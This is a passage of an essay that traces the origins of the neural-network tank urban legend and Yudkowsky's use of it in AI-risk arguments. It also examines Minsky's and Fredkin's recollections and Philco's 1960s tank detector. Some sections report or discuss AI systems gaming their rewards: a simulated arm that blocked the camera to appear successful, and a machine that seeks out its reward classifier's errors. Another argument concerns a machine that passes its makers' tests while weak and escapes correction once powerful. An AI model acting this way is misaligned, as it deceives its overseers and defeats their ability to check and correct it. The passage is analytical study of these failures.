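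The lack of a traceable original source is better evidence. Branwen compares the tank story with the folklore that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence thought one graduate student could solve computer vision in a summer. The Dartmouth story is badly distorted, but it can be traced to a real 1955 proposal for a "2 month, 10 man study", made in the hope of a significant advance on one or more problems. Citations for the tank story go back only as far as Dreyfus or someone equally recent.

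Exact details are weak evidence that the story is true. *Why Do Urban Legends Go Viral?* (Guerini and Strapparava, 2016) argues that successful legends copy the who, where and when of a news report to be believable, while keeping the emotional pull of a fairy tale. Arizona and the locked vault make the tank story more believable in this way. A true report would have such details too, but some of them could be looked up, such as a contractor or a test range. The versions of the tank story contain almost no details that can be looked up, apart from the DARPA project and the missile trials in Germany.

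*Incident 29* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm done by AI systems, describes the story as "potentially apocryphal" but dates the incident to 20 September 2011. It marks the date as not estimated and names the US government as both the alleged developer and the injured party. Branwen's collection has one item from that day, a comment by Thom Blake, who had heard the story in a computer ethics class and at conferences but had failed to track it down. The database draws on Branwen's page, so an editor probably mistook the date of the comment for the date of the event.

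Tanks appear in every version Branwen found, but Branwen was looking for stories about tanks, and the same plot also circulates without them. The plot doesn't need tanks, and Whitby jokes that he will leave his readers to guess why it was "tanks and not tea-cups". Their persistence may still mean that they were in the original story, which would fit a real attempt to detect tanks. In the forum discussion where Miller told his version, another member had just described a Japanese underground railway that used a neural network to close the turnstiles when the platforms were full. It worked for months, then locked the turnstiles on a public holiday when hardly anyone was there, because it had learned to read the station clock. The member couldn't remember where he had heard the story.

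## Eliezer Yudkowsky's use of the story and the search for its source

Most tellers use the tank story to warn programmers to choose their photographs carefully. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky used it to argue against a plan for making very intelligent machines safe. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed in 2001 training relatively simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that the powerful machines would aim to make people happy. Yudkowsky thought that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces, because its training would have included nothing to show that these didn't count as happiness.

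Yudkowsky starts by counting the possible rules for sorting images. A black-and-white image with 256 points on each side has 65,536 points, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. A rule assigns yes or no to each one, so the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of that number. With only three points, there are 8 possible images and 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Each labelled image rules out half the remaining rules, so 8 are left after five labels. For any unlabelled image, four of those rules assign yes and four assign no. A learner can go beyond its examples only if it favours some rules over others from the start, which is called its inductive bias.

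Yudkowsky then imagines a training set in which three smiles are labelled yes, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car are labelled no. "Human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all of these examples, and the two rules give different answers only when the machine encounters a molecular smiley face. The machine's inductive bias determines which rule it adopts, but the correct rule depends on what its makers want. The Dreyfus brothers had made much the same point in 1992, but they concluded that a network must resemble a human brain. Yudkowsky concluded that the makers must somehow convey their values, which no set of examples can fully contain because nobody has thought of all the borderline cases. For instance, a machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether switching off a patient's life support is murder.

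The arithmetic shows only that a wrong rule can fit the examples. The tank story suggests that a real network would adopt such a rule and that the usual test would miss it. Yudkowsky also told the story in a chapter on artificial intelligence and global risk, where he worries that a machine's situation changes as it grows more powerful. While a machine whose goal is to produce smiles is weaker than its makers, it can produce them only by pleasing its makers, so it passes every test they set. It behaves differently once it can produce smiles in other ways, and by then it may be too powerful to correct.

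In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky calls the story a parable that "might or might not be fact", and a note to the chapter says that he could not find a first-hand report. The note refers readers to Fraser's page and to Franklin and Crochat's programming tutorial, which disagree on whether the network was detecting hidden tanks or telling Soviet tanks from American ones.

### Hibbard's objection

Hibbard read a draft of the chapter and thought the example unfair. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he pointed out that Yudkowsky's machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy and yet cannot tell a smiley face from a human face. In an email of 15 June 2006, he dismissed the tank network too as "a failure of intelligence". He called it "the US Army's primitive neural network experiments", so he seems to have assumed that the experiments took place.

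Yudkowsky's answer, which Hibbard quotes in the email, was that any machine can tell two different pictures apart, but it also has to group them as its makers intended. He thought even a planet-sized network would have made the same mistake as the army's network if it had learned from the same photographs. He added that if the army had wanted a weather detector and used the same photographs with the same labels, it might have been dismayed to get a network that detected tanks.

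The reversal is a good reply because it shows that learning the weather was not stupid in itself. The remark about the planet is overstated. If inductive bias determines which rule a network learns, as Yudkowsky argues, a different network might have learned to detect tanks, and the photographs alone can't rule out that a very large one would. A capable machine would probably also have learned from more than 100 photographs.

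Hibbard answered that people largely agree on what counts as a human being, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. Modern language models are evidence for this, since they can readily distinguish a molecular smiley face from a happy person. But a machine can learn what people mean by a word without having that as its goal. Hibbard had already revised his plan in 2004 so that human expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful machine might then mass-produce things that express agreement.

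### Biased photographs and badly written rewards

Late in *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard's machine classifies as smiling exactly the faces that Hibbard would. He thinks the result would still be horrible, because the machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. The fault would be in its reward, the score it was built to maximise, because its makers wanted happiness but rewarded smiles.

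*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* separates this fault from dataset bias and treats it as more dangerous. One of its examples is a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner connected it to a neural network. He rewarded speed and penalised hitting the bumper sensors, hoping it would learn not to bump into things. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back. More practice in more rooms would not have helped, since driving backwards earned a better score. The owner would have had to change the score or add a sensor.

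| | Biased photographs | Badly written reward |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | the examples pair the label with something else | the score measures the wrong thing |
| Performance in new conditions | the score falls | the score can stay high |
| Effect of more varied data | can remove the fault | leaves it in place |
| Effect of a better learner | may help or make no difference | often makes the result worse |

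The tank story belongs entirely in the middle column. The army's labels were correct, and a high score on varied photographs would have been what it wanted. The story therefore illustrates Yudkowsky's argument about molecular smiley faces quite well, but it hardly illustrates his argument about permanent smiles. The two arguments are easy to confuse because both involve a machine doing something its makers didn't intend.

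The faults can also combine when the makers use a trained classifier to supply the reward. Branwen describes a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which a simulated robot arm got its reward from a second network, trained to predict human judgements. The arm learned to stop between the camera and its target, where it only appeared to have reached the goal. The reward was wrong because people had judged the arm from a misleading view. Branwen holds that no amount of data can repair a wrong reward. That is true of the vacuum cleaner, but judgements from a second camera could have helped the arm. Hibbard's first plan also used a trained classifier to supply the reward, so the tank story was a fairer comparison than he allowed. However, a tank detector only sorts the photographs it receives, while a machine rewarded by a classifier can get more reward by seeking out cases that the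 classifier gets wrong.

### The search on LessWrong

Yudkowsky's readers wanted to know whether the experiment had happened. In September 2011, people on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, discussed the story in a thread called *Machine learning and unintended consequences*. The person who started the thread remembered seeing the source online but could no longer find it.

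A commenter called pedanterrific suggested a November 1993 report on data collected at Fort Carson, an army base in Colorado. The commenter believed these were probably the most commonly reused data in the field, but thought the report almost certainly wasn't the source unless people had greatly exaggerated the story. Kaufman pointed out in *Detecting Tanks* that the report came too late to be the source, because the Dreyfus brothers had published their version in 1992.

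Another lead came from a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who had found a document citing a 1996 textbook, *Building Neural Networks* by David Skapura and Peter Gordon, as the source. A reader who searched the text found a passage on recognising tanks in radar images, but no cloudy days. The nearest match was a system for recognising aircraft, which failed when the plane came close to the ground because it had learned to look for the darkest part of the image. The similarity may explain why the book was cited, but a textbook from 1996 could not have been the origin either.

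The searchers traced the story back to the Dreyfus brothers' paper, and Kaufman turned his comments into the post of December 2015. He gave three reasons for thinking someone had made the story up. First, even the earliest sources called it a legend or possibly apocryphal, although he thought the events could have been only five to ten years old in 1992. Second, the story lets its audience feel superior to people who were experts at the time. Third, many people would have worked on such a project, and none of them had come forward to correct the story.

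On 1 October 2017, Kaufman added a correction admitting that people had been working on the problem much earlier than he had thought. A commenter had found a 1964 paper by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall that looked like a possible source. Kaufman had quoted the Dreyfus brothers' early date for the story, but he had also read Fraser's later one.

The correction undermines more of the post than the one sentence Kaufman withdrew. A true story could easily have become a legend in thirty years, so it matters much less that early tellers called it one. The participants' silence is also less surprising if most of them had retired before the story reached the internet. The point about feeling superior still holds, but it mainly explains why people like the story. Experts do make embarrassing mistakes, and in the usual version these experts had held back half their photographs as a precaution.

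In 2013 Yudkowsky received an email from Edward Fredkin, who said that the story came from a remark he had made at a meeting. Branwen collected the email, the 1964 paper and the many retellings, along with a proposed history of how the story grew.

Some of this work then went into the AI Incident Database, whose editors list their entry on the story as a candidate for removal from the main catalogue because it may be apocryphal. One of the reports filed under the entry, *Report 422*, is a copy of Branwen's page, which argues that the incident probably never happened. Anyone who cites the entry as a source is relying on the same retellings.

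### Missing sources and secret work

Branwen states the conclusion with varying confidence, from "this probably never happened" to "definitely not real as usually told". Apart from the proposed history, two general arguments support it: citations for the story always end at Dreyfus or someone equally recent, and the story has nearly all the marks of an urban legend.

The chain of citations shows that the later writers had no evidence of their own. It says less about Dreyfus, who cited nothing and may have heard the story from someone who knew more. The real question is how often a true event of this kind would leave a report that the searchers could find. If it would do so nine times out of ten, then finding nothing cuts the odds that the story is true to a tenth of what they were. If it would do so only half the time, the odds are merely halved. (Both figures assume that an invented experiment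 leaves no report.)

Branwen's search covered Google and its book and paper searches, the Libgen library of pirated texts, and several forums. These are good places to find published and digitised material, but they would not include an unpublished contract report in an army archive. Such a report might also have been secret. Kanal, who worked on a tank detector at Philco in the early 1960s, wrote that the army classified the final reports. O'Connor (2022) found early work on recognising features in images, including work with Rosenblatt's perceptron, in declassified CIA papers about sixty years after it was done.

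Branwen replies that after half a century an army programme would normally have produced declassified reports and spin-off projects. That argument has some force. O'Connor's papers show that such records can emerge, but also that this can take a long time, and somebody had to look for them. Embarrassment could have had the same effect as secrecy, since researchers seldom rush to publish a failure. But it explains fifty years of silence less well, because many scientists enjoy telling stories about their own old mistakes.

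Secrecy is only a partial defense of the story, because it could excuse the lack of evidence for almost any story about an army. It's also odd that no document or witness has appeared when the supposed secret is so well known among machine learning students. And the one tank project whose reports the army is known to have classified was a success, by Kanal's account. The missing report is evidence against the story, but it comes closer to halving the odds that the story is true than to cutting them to a tenth.

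The story's marks of an urban legend are weaker evidence against it than their number suggests. Branwen mentions a clear dramatic arc, humour, a moral, a respected institution, a grain of truth, and a plot "too good not to pass along". All of these help a story spread, but true stories can have them too. The Dartmouth proposal and the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow were both real, and people turned both into legends. The mark that separates legends from reports is that each teller heard the story from somebody else. Branwen's argument from these marks therefore largely repeats the argument that the story has no known source.

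### Whether to keep telling it

Fraser thinks it hardly matters whether the story is true, because it perfectly illustrates what he considers the biggest problem with neural networks, that nobody can understand a large one. He is right for some purposes. A teacher who wants to show that a network can pass a held-out test and still have learned the wrong thing needs only a possible case, and the tank story is short and easy to remember. The teacher can avoid deceiving anyone by calling it a legend.

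But a possible case can't show how common a problem is, and Fraser's "biggest" is a claim about real networks. The story also doesn't suit his moral very well, because his researchers solve the mystery by looking at the photographs, without having to understand the network. Yudkowsky has a similar difficulty. His arithmetic is valid without the tank story, but he would need evidence from real learners to show that they tend to choose the wrong rule.

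Branwen thinks people should stop telling the story, partly because fiction already has too much influence on discussions of AI, as the constant references to *The Terminator* show. Students also can't learn from a legend how often dataset bias occurs or how much harm it does, and researchers can't use one to test their methods for detecting it. This is the strongest argument against the story, because real examples can serve all the same purposes, and readers can check them.

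Branwen also fears that the story makes people complacent by suggesting that neural networks are toys whose failures are funny and easy to diagnose. Modern networks are powerful, and they can fail in ways that are much harder to understand, such as when somebody alters an image to fool them. The story could well have this effect on some audiences, but Branwen offers no evidence that it does, and Yudkowsky told it to make people more afraid of powerful machines. Branwen adds that dataset bias tends to correct itself, because a system in use produces new examples from its own errors. That works only if somebody notices the errors. An army whose detector missed every tank in sunshine would have to find those tanks by other means before adding them to the training set.

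One of the real cases in Branwen's collection comes from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose project trained a classifier to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens were kept in vials sorted into boxes by class, and students photographed them in alcohol, one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, with different patterns on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the parts of the image it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Although he already knew the tank story, Dietterich had made what he called "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". He concluded that one should always randomise the order, even without knowing what might go wrong, which is more practical advice than the legend's usual moral.

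## What Marvin Minsky and Edward Fredkin remembered

Nearly everyone who tells the tank story heard it from somebody else. Marvin Minsky and Edward Fredkin at least worked with computers in the 1960s, when perceptrons were new. Minsky told his version on camera in 2011. Fredkin wrote his in an email in 2013, and only he says he was present for any of it.

### Minsky's two perceptrons

The television producer Christopher Sykes recorded Minsky's recollections in January 2011 for a website that shows them as short clips. In one clip, *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, Minsky says that perceptrons did some useful and remarkable things, but that other results only seemed remarkable and "turned out to be accidents". The tanks are the second of his two examples.

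Researchers at "one of our research institutions" in the United States trained a perceptron for military purposes on pictures of a forest, some with camouflaged tanks and some without. After a little training, it separated the two sets perfectly. A few hours later, the researchers discovered to their embarrassment that the two rolls of film had been developed differently. One set of pictures was slightly darker than the other, and the perceptron was just measuring the total amount of light. Minsky adds that it was "very clever of the perceptron" to find a way to tell them apart.

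This is the only version in Branwen's collection in which developing the film caused the difference. It is a good explanation, because a whole roll is normally developed together, and a little more time or warmth changes every picture on it. The two sets could have differed even if the photographers had taken them in the same wood on the same afternoon. Putting both kinds of scene on each roll would have prevented this.

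The failure is also least serious in Minsky's version, where the researchers find the mistake themselves on the same day, without a client's test or a failed demonstration. The missing report is therefore weaker evidence against his version than against Fraser's, since a mistake found so quickly might never have been mentioned in a contract report. In the next clip, *Why we should publish failures in AI research* (2011), Minsky complains that researchers in artificial intelligence hardly ever publish their failures, partly because they might lose the company that funds their work, but he doesn't say that this happened with the tanks.

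He also doesn't say how he knows about them or whether the researchers tested their explanation. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out that he is as vague as everyone else about who did the work, where and when.

Minsky's first example is much more definite. A friend in Italy had a perceptron, "a big machine", that looked at pages of music. The friend trained it to tell chorales (four-part hymns) by Bach from chorales by students at the local conservatory. Minsky noticed that the bottom corner of the pages in one set had a single whole note, while in the other set, which he thinks was the students', it usually had four quarter notes. He first says it was the left corner and then the right. The right makes more sense because a page of music ends there. A whole note is a hollow oval and a quarter note is solid with a stem, so four quarter notes put more ink in the corner. A perceptron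 could have detected that difference from a few points of the image.

Minsky told his friend his guess, and the friend went through the pages and said it was right. So in the Bach story Minsky says what he did himself, and someone else confirms the finding. But this check would show only that the difference was there, and Minsky doesn't say whether his friend covered the corners and ran the machine again.

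The Bach story makes it more believable that early perceptrons had accidents of this kind, but it adds nothing to Minsky's evidence about the tanks. If anything, someone who had already seen one such accident would be inclined to believe a report of another without asking for details.

In October 2017, Tom White said that Minsky had told a tank story in MIT classes twenty years earlier, in about 1997. Branwen reports that White gave no details except that the results were supposedly "classified", so we don't know whether the cue in that version was the weather or something else. Secrecy would fit a real project such as Philco's, but a lecturer could also have claimed it to explain why he had no reference to give students.

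### Fredkin's remark from the audience

Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky on 26 February 2013 that the story "comes from me". About half a century earlier, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where someone gave a paper on training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. At the end of the talk, Fredkin stood up and said it was obvious that the picture with the tanks was taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

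Fredkin says he heard a speaker report a success, doubted it, made a remark and suggested an explanation. He does not say that anyone tested the explanation, that the net failed on new pictures, or that an army had paid for the work. He also doesn't name the speaker or say how the speaker replied.

Fredkin witnessed only what the speaker showed, and his evidence about that is limited. He mentions only two pictures. If these came from a larger collection, the weather in the others may have been mixed. A picture can also look dim because of its exposure or printing. Sharp shadows would have been better evidence of sunshine, but Fredkin doesn't mention any.

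Branwen argues that nobody ever confirmed Fredkin's explanation, because the field was so small that Fredkin would have heard about it and said so in the email. Gardner Hendrie's *Oral History of Ed Fredkin* (2006), an interview for the Computer History Museum, supports the claim that he would have said so. Fredkin describes a debate in IBM's boardroom with the head of Future Systems, a giant project meant to replace everything the company made. He argued that its goals were impossible, and he says IBM cancelled it two weeks later. Someone who tells that story is unlikely to have left out a test that proved him right about the tanks.

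The two accounts differ on nearly every point except the brightness:

| | Minsky's video, 2011 | Fredkin's email, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | an unnamed American research institution | a meeting in Los Angeles |
| Date | not given | about 1963 |
| Machine | a perceptron | a "random net" |
| Scene | a forest, with or without camouflaged tanks | a field, with or without tanks |
| Why one set was darker | the developing of the film | cloud |
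| Who noticed | the researchers, within hours | Fredkin, at the end of the talk |
| Confirmed? | yes, according to Minsky | he doesn't say |

### Memory after fifty years

Both men were recalling something from decades earlier, and by then the story was famous. The producers of the 1991 television series that included the story had interviewed Minsky, so he could have picked up parts of it then. Fredkin was writing to a man who had published the story at least twice.

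Details in Fredkin's account that match a printed version are therefore weak evidence of a real memory. He described tanks in sunshine and a single location, and both details appear in the Dreyfus texts of 1992. Yudkowsky's version has the tanks under cloud, but that difference proves little. Fredkin's phrase "random net" is better evidence, because it is not the usual term in later versions and it fits the early perceptrons, which were randomly wired.

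Stephen Wolfram, who knew Fredkin for forty years, checked another of Fredkin's memories while going through archives and documents for his biographical essay *Programmer of the Universe*. In 2015, Fredkin told him that the chemist Linus Pauling, who had taught Fredkin at Caltech in 1952–53, once mentioned niobium in answer to a question. Fredkin had never heard of it. He said he read in a newspaper the same day that Pauling was just back from Europe, where he had chaired the committee that gave the metal columbium its new name, niobium. Wolfram found that the decision dated from 1949 and did not specifically involve Pauling, although Pauling had travelled to London shortly before the 1952 school year.

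Two years after the email, Fredkin remembered a real journey from his youth but connected it to the wrong event, which made a better story. If his email was accurate to the same degree, he probably did hear a talk about tanks, but the sunshine and the exact words of his remark are less certain.

His claim to be the source of the story is weaker still. He remembered making the remark, but he could only infer that every later version came from it, since someone else might have raised the same objection at another talk. He made a similar inference about IBM, telling Hendrie that the cancellation "had to do with that meeting, of course", although nobody at the company had told him so.

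Minsky's memory of the tanks is harder to check because it contains so little. In *The problem with perceptrons*, the clip before the one about the tanks, he says that he and his colleagues took several years to prove that certain networks could not do some things, such as count the objects in a picture, and published the work around 1970. He was therefore well placed to hear about an accident in somebody's laboratory. As a critic of perceptrons, he also had a reason to enjoy and repeat the story, though he tells it without malice. In the perceptrons clip, he is annoyed with neural network researchers for believing a rumour that a new way of training had removed the limits he had proved, but his tank story, as he tells it, is no better sourced than that rumour.

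### Two old friends

Minsky and Fredkin agreed that an early network sorted tank pictures by brightness, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if they had never met. They had been friends since the 1950s, and either could have heard the story from the other at any time in fifty years. Fredkin told Hendrie that he met Minsky soon after the Air Force sent him to Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre run by MIT, and that he later got his employer, the research firm BBN, to hire Minsky as a consultant. Wolfram adds that Minsky became a board member and consultant at Information International, the company Fredkin founded after leaving BBN in 1961, and that in 1968 Minsky helped persuade MIT to hire Fredkin. In *My relationship with Richard Feynman*, Minsky says that he based a paper on physics partly on Fredkin's ideas.

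According to Wolfram, Minsky and Fredkin travelled to Los Angeles in 1961 with the computer scientist John McCarthy for a meeting at the System Development Corporation, which wrote software for air defence, and spent a free evening with the physicist Richard Feynman. A *Technology Review* article quoted in *40 Years of Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* (2021) dates the visit to Feynman to 1962 and says they had gone to hear McCarthy speak at Caltech. Wolfram's date is probably better, because he connects the trip with a footnote in an article that Fredkin published in 1963. Either date would fit Fredkin's "about half a century ago". Nobody mentions a paper about tanks on that trip, but if that was the meeting where Fredkin stood up, Minsky may have been in the room.

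*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* explains Fredkin's presence at the talk by placing his company in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. This is less likely for the company's first year or two because, according to Wolfram, it started in Maynard, Massachusetts, and moved its main operations to California only as it grew. It is at least as plausible that Fredkin was visiting from the east coast.

The company's work might also explain why Minsky's version involves rolls of film. Its first big product was a film reader, which passed light from a computer screen through each frame and used a sensor to measure how much came through. The machine first read records of ocean currents, and then army film of radar screens that had tracked incoming missiles. A roll that came out of the developer too dark would affect such readings, and a consultant to the company would probably have known that. Minsky may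 have remembered Fredkin's remark about a bright picture and a dim one, and explained the difference with a cause he knew from film readers. But this is only a guess, and he may just as well have heard about a separate accident.

### Which of them started it

Minsky had the better opportunity to spread the story, since he taught at MIT for decades and many people say they first heard it in a class. In his version the researchers discover their mistake, so later tellers would not have had to invent that ending. Fernando Pereira's 1994 version slightly supports the idea that the story came from Minsky, because there too the pictures differ in average brightness and nobody mentions the weather. The main problem is that the earliest evidence of Minsky telling the story is from about 1997, several years after it had appeared on television and in the Dreyfus texts. He also never says that it started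 with him.

Fredkin does say so, and he gives a place and an approximate date, which is earlier than that of any known version. His account would explain why nobody has found a report of the failure, because it may never have happened. Branwen proposes a history of the legend that begins with Fredkin's objection. In this history, the speaker, perhaps from the Philco project, could not have known on the spot whether Fredkin was right. Someone in the audience liked the objection and repeated it, and in time people turned the suspicion into a fact. Different tellers then made up different details, such as how the researchers found out and why the pictures differed. Eventually a version reached Hubert Dreyfus, who published it.

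Each step is plausible, and turning "perhaps it learned the brightness" into "it had learned the brightness" is a small change compared with others in this story. But Branwen has no version from the 1960s or 1970s to show the change, and nobody else is known to have connected the story with Fredkin. The history also starts from his email, so it can't be evidence that the email is accurate.

Fredkin has the better claim, mainly because he describes something he did himself, while Minsky reports what unnamed people did. Minsky may still have popularized the story, if he heard it from his friend Fredkin and told it to his students as a finding. Both accounts could be true if somebody checked the photographs within a few hours of Fredkin's remark and found that the cause was how they were developed, not the weather. But then Minsky would have known the outcome, and Fredkin would almost certainly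 have heard it from him.

### Records that could settle it

The obvious place to start is the programmes of meetings held in Los Angeles between about 1960 and 1965, beginning with the one at the System Development Corporation. Branwen also suggests Caltech and the RAND Corporation as possible hosts. A programme that listed a paper on detecting tanks would confirm the talk and probably give the speaker's name. If the organisers also printed or recorded the discussion that followed the talk, it might include Fredkin's remark. Finding no such paper would count only slightly against his account, because a small meeting may never have had a printed programme.

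Fredkin's papers are at MIT, and Wolfram recorded many hours of oral history with him in 2014. Letters or travel records from the early 1960s would be the most useful, since Dreyfus's account could not have influenced them. A recording from 2014 could add details, such as the speaker's name, but it would have the same weakness as the email.

A student's dated notes from a lecture before 1991 would show that Minsky was telling the story before it reached television. The complete interviews for the 1991 series, if they survive, might show whether the producers got it from him or from Dreyfus. The Italian perceptron, a big machine that sorted Bach from student exercises, may also have left some trace, and finding one would show how well Minsky remembered such things.

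None of these records would show what the network in Los Angeles had learned. Finding that out would require the photographs or the notes of the people who trained it. Anyone with the photographs could measure whether the pictures with tanks were brighter than the rest.

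## Philco's tank detector of the early 1960s

In 1962 and 1963, engineers at Philco, an American electronics company, designed a classifier for the US Army to find tanks in aerial photographs. The project dates from about the right time for the tank story, and people looking for a real origin usually propose it. One of its papers led Kaufman to correct his post.

The first paper is a 1962–63 report by Harley, Bryan, Kanal, Taylor and Grayum on the automatic screening of photographs. Kanal and Randall followed it in 1964 with a conference paper, *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes the report, summarises the conference paper and reprints Kanal's later recollections. The account of the 1964 experiment below relies on that summary. In a 1968 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), the engineers Harley,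 Kanal and Randall describe the design more fully, explaining how such a machine should work and how hard it would be to test.

### A million points in every frame

Reconnaissance aircraft brought back more film than photo interpreters could examine, so the machine was meant to pick out the frames worth their time, not to replace them. Harley, Kanal and Randall give figures they call typical of the photographs the Army supplied for this work. An aircraft at 2,000 feet photographs a square of ground 1,000 feet on each side, and the smallest detail is about a foot across, so each frame has a million points. A tank with a small border around it takes up 12 by 25 points.

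The machine moves a window of that size across the frame and decides at every point whether the window contains a tank. It has to do this for 60 orientations, because a tank can face any direction, and for 100 kinds of target. That makes six billion decisions per frame. The engineers wanted at most one false alarm in 100 frames, or one in 600 billion decisions, while finding 95% of the tanks in the open.

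A detector that only measured the total light in a picture, like the one in Minsky's version, would have failed at this. It would have reported tanks all over a bright frame and none in a dim one, and the engineers would have noticed as soon as they tried a whole frame. But it could have passed a test on small pictures cut out in advance, and the 1964 experiment seems to have been such a test. Branwen describes its material as "tiny binary aerial photos", meaning small pictures in which every point is black or white.

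### Threshold units and their weights

Philco's classifier consisted of threshold units, each with a yes-or-no output like a perceptron's. Kanal recalled in 1991 that each unit in the first layer received one small patch of the picture, that the patches overlapped, and that the outputs went to two further levels of units. The 1968 paper describes only one further level.

The engineers used patches because they had few pictures of enemy tanks. A single unit connected to all 300 points of the window needs 300 weights, and a more powerful rule that also uses every pair of points needs about 45,000. Nobody can estimate that many weights reliably from a small collection. In their worked example, the engineers divided the window into 27 overlapping patches of 5 by 6 points. Each patch needed only 30 weights, and the same tank pictures could be used for all 27 patches. They then used a fresh set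 of pictures to estimate the 27 weights for the final decision. They estimated that this was about as difficult as fitting one simple rule to 57 points.

They did not train the units by correcting mistakes, as Rosenblatt did with the perceptron. They calculated the weights directly from the whole collection, and argued that repeated corrections had no advantage when all the examples were available at once. One method they mention is the statistician R. A. Fisher's linear discriminant. When the inputs vary independently, it makes each weight proportional to

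(average in tank pictures − average in other pictures) / variance

where the variance measures how much the input varies among pictures of the same kind. An input that averages 10 units higher in the tank pictures, with a variance of 20, gets a weight of ½.

This calculation does not depend on why the averages differ. If all the tank pictures were sunnier, points on bare ground would get positive weights, just as they might in a perceptron. Philco's statistical method therefore did not protect against the mistake in the story, and any protection had to come from how the engineers chose or prepared the pictures.

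### What the Laplacian removes

According to Branwen, Philco prepared the pictures with an operation called the Laplacian, which picks out edges. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes the engineers' early report as saying that it "eliminates absolute brightness scale". In its simplest form, the operation multiplies the brightness of a point by four and subtracts the brightness of its four neighbours. Here is a point with a brightness of 40, surrounded by its neighbours:

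| | 30 | |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | **40** | 30 |
| | 20 | |

The result is 160 − 110, or 50. This is what happens when the light changes:

| Change to the picture | Centre | Neighbours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30, 30, 30, 20 | 50 |
| 60 added to every point | 100 | 90, 90, 90, 80 | 50 |
| Every point doubled | 80 | 60, 60, 60, 40 | 100 |

Adding the same brightness to every point doesn't change the result, because four times the centre and the sum of its four neighbours rise by the same amount. Gradual shading disappears too. If the brightness goes from 10 to 20 to 30 from left to right, and the points above and below the centre are both 20, the result is 80 − 80, or zero. A classifier that receives only these results can't measure the total light in the original picture.

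Doubling the value of every point, however, doubles the result. That matters because the sun mostly multiplies the light reaching a camera, and because the machine needs a threshold to turn the results into black and white. Suppose it marks a point as an edge if the result is above 75. The point in the example is not an edge in the original picture, but it becomes one when the contrast doubles. Pictures with strong contrast would then have more edge points, and units in the next layer could count them. Sunshine could therefore still affect the machine's answer, and so could a difference in developing the film, which changes contrast as well as darkness.

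A threshold of zero would prevent this, because doubling a number doesn't change its sign. So would a threshold that rose with the contrast of each picture. With either threshold, sunshine would still add shadows, which have their own edges. Whether Philco's machine had this weakness depends on which threshold the engineers used. Branwen found the engineers' explanation of the Laplacian "somewhat opaque" and doubted that the classifier could have learned overall brightness. The arithmetic supports that doubt, but it doesn't rule out the classifier having learned contrast.

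The engineers were aware of the danger. Branwen notes that in their preliminary studies they were already interested in correcting pictures for brightness and altitude. In the 1968 paper they warn that a rival optical machine would need a threshold that compensated for "variations in average overall illumination". They probably didn't overlook the difference between sunny and cloudy days, although Dietterich's bubbles show that people can know about this kind of mistake and still make it.

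### Where the pictures came from

The choice of pictures matters more than the Laplacian. Branwen thinks Philco's photographs were taken from too low an altitude to show clouds, and in similar and possibly controlled light. If the camera pointed straight down, the pictures also showed no sky, which would rule out the cue in Fraser's version.

In the introduction to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen goes further and says that the researchers "correctly constructed their training dataset" and so could not have had the problem in the story. The best way to construct such a dataset from aerial photographs is to cut samples with and without tanks from the same frames. A frame of a million points has room for more than 3,000 separate windows of 300 points, and nearly all of them would contain no tank. Samples cut from one frame share the same weather, time and roll of film. If Philco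 chose its samples this way, the details of the threshold hardly matter, but if the pictures with and without tanks came from different flights, a difference in contrast could still have misled the classifier.

Branwen also says that the number of images in the 1964 paper matches the story. The match is weak evidence of a connection, because the usual figure of 200 photographs first appears in Fraser's version, more than thirty years after the experiment. Round numbers of that size are also common in small experiments.

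### A success that the Army classified

In the foreword to a 1991 book on neural networks and statistical pattern recognition, Kanal wrote that the method "worked well enough in practice" that the Army agency paying for the project classified the final reports, although the project had been unclassified until then. Philco could not publish the results. The money it had been promised for the next stage then went to a group working on optical filtering, which uses lenses and light to compare the whole photograph with a pattern at once.

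Kanal gives the kind of first-hand account that the tank story lacks, but he was writing nearly thirty years later about his own work, and he gives no error rate. An army might also move its money in this way after discovering that a detector failed on new photographs. Kanal attributes the shift in funding to the fashion for optical methods, and the 1968 paper supports him. He and his colleagues spend several pages of it arguing that optical systems would be too slow and inflexible, so he did not invent the rivalry later as an excuse. The Air Force paid for the preparation of that paper, which suggests that military sponsors had not given up on the team.

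"Worked well enough" can hardly mean that the machine had met the standard the engineers set in 1968. Harley, Kanal and Randall calculate that finding 59 tanks in a row would be reasonable proof that a machine finds at least 95% of them, because a machine that finds exactly 95% has slightly less than a one in twenty chance of doing so. One miss would raise the number of tanks needed to 93. False alarms are much harder to test. A trial machine that looked for only one kind of target would have to search 30,000 frames in every orientation without a false alarm. An ordinary computer would need years for this, so the engineers wanted to build a fast prototype first.

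The success of 1962–63 was therefore probably a good score on a limited number of samples. Philco checked its work on pictures it had not used in the design, and a graph in the 1968 paper shows that scores on the design pictures were misleadingly good. But that check, like the vault in Fraser's version, could not have exposed dataset bias. Branwen found no mention of a field trial or any other test that could have exposed it. Branwen also found no mention of failure in the 1964 paper or Kanal's foreword.

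### A Philco talk in Los Angeles

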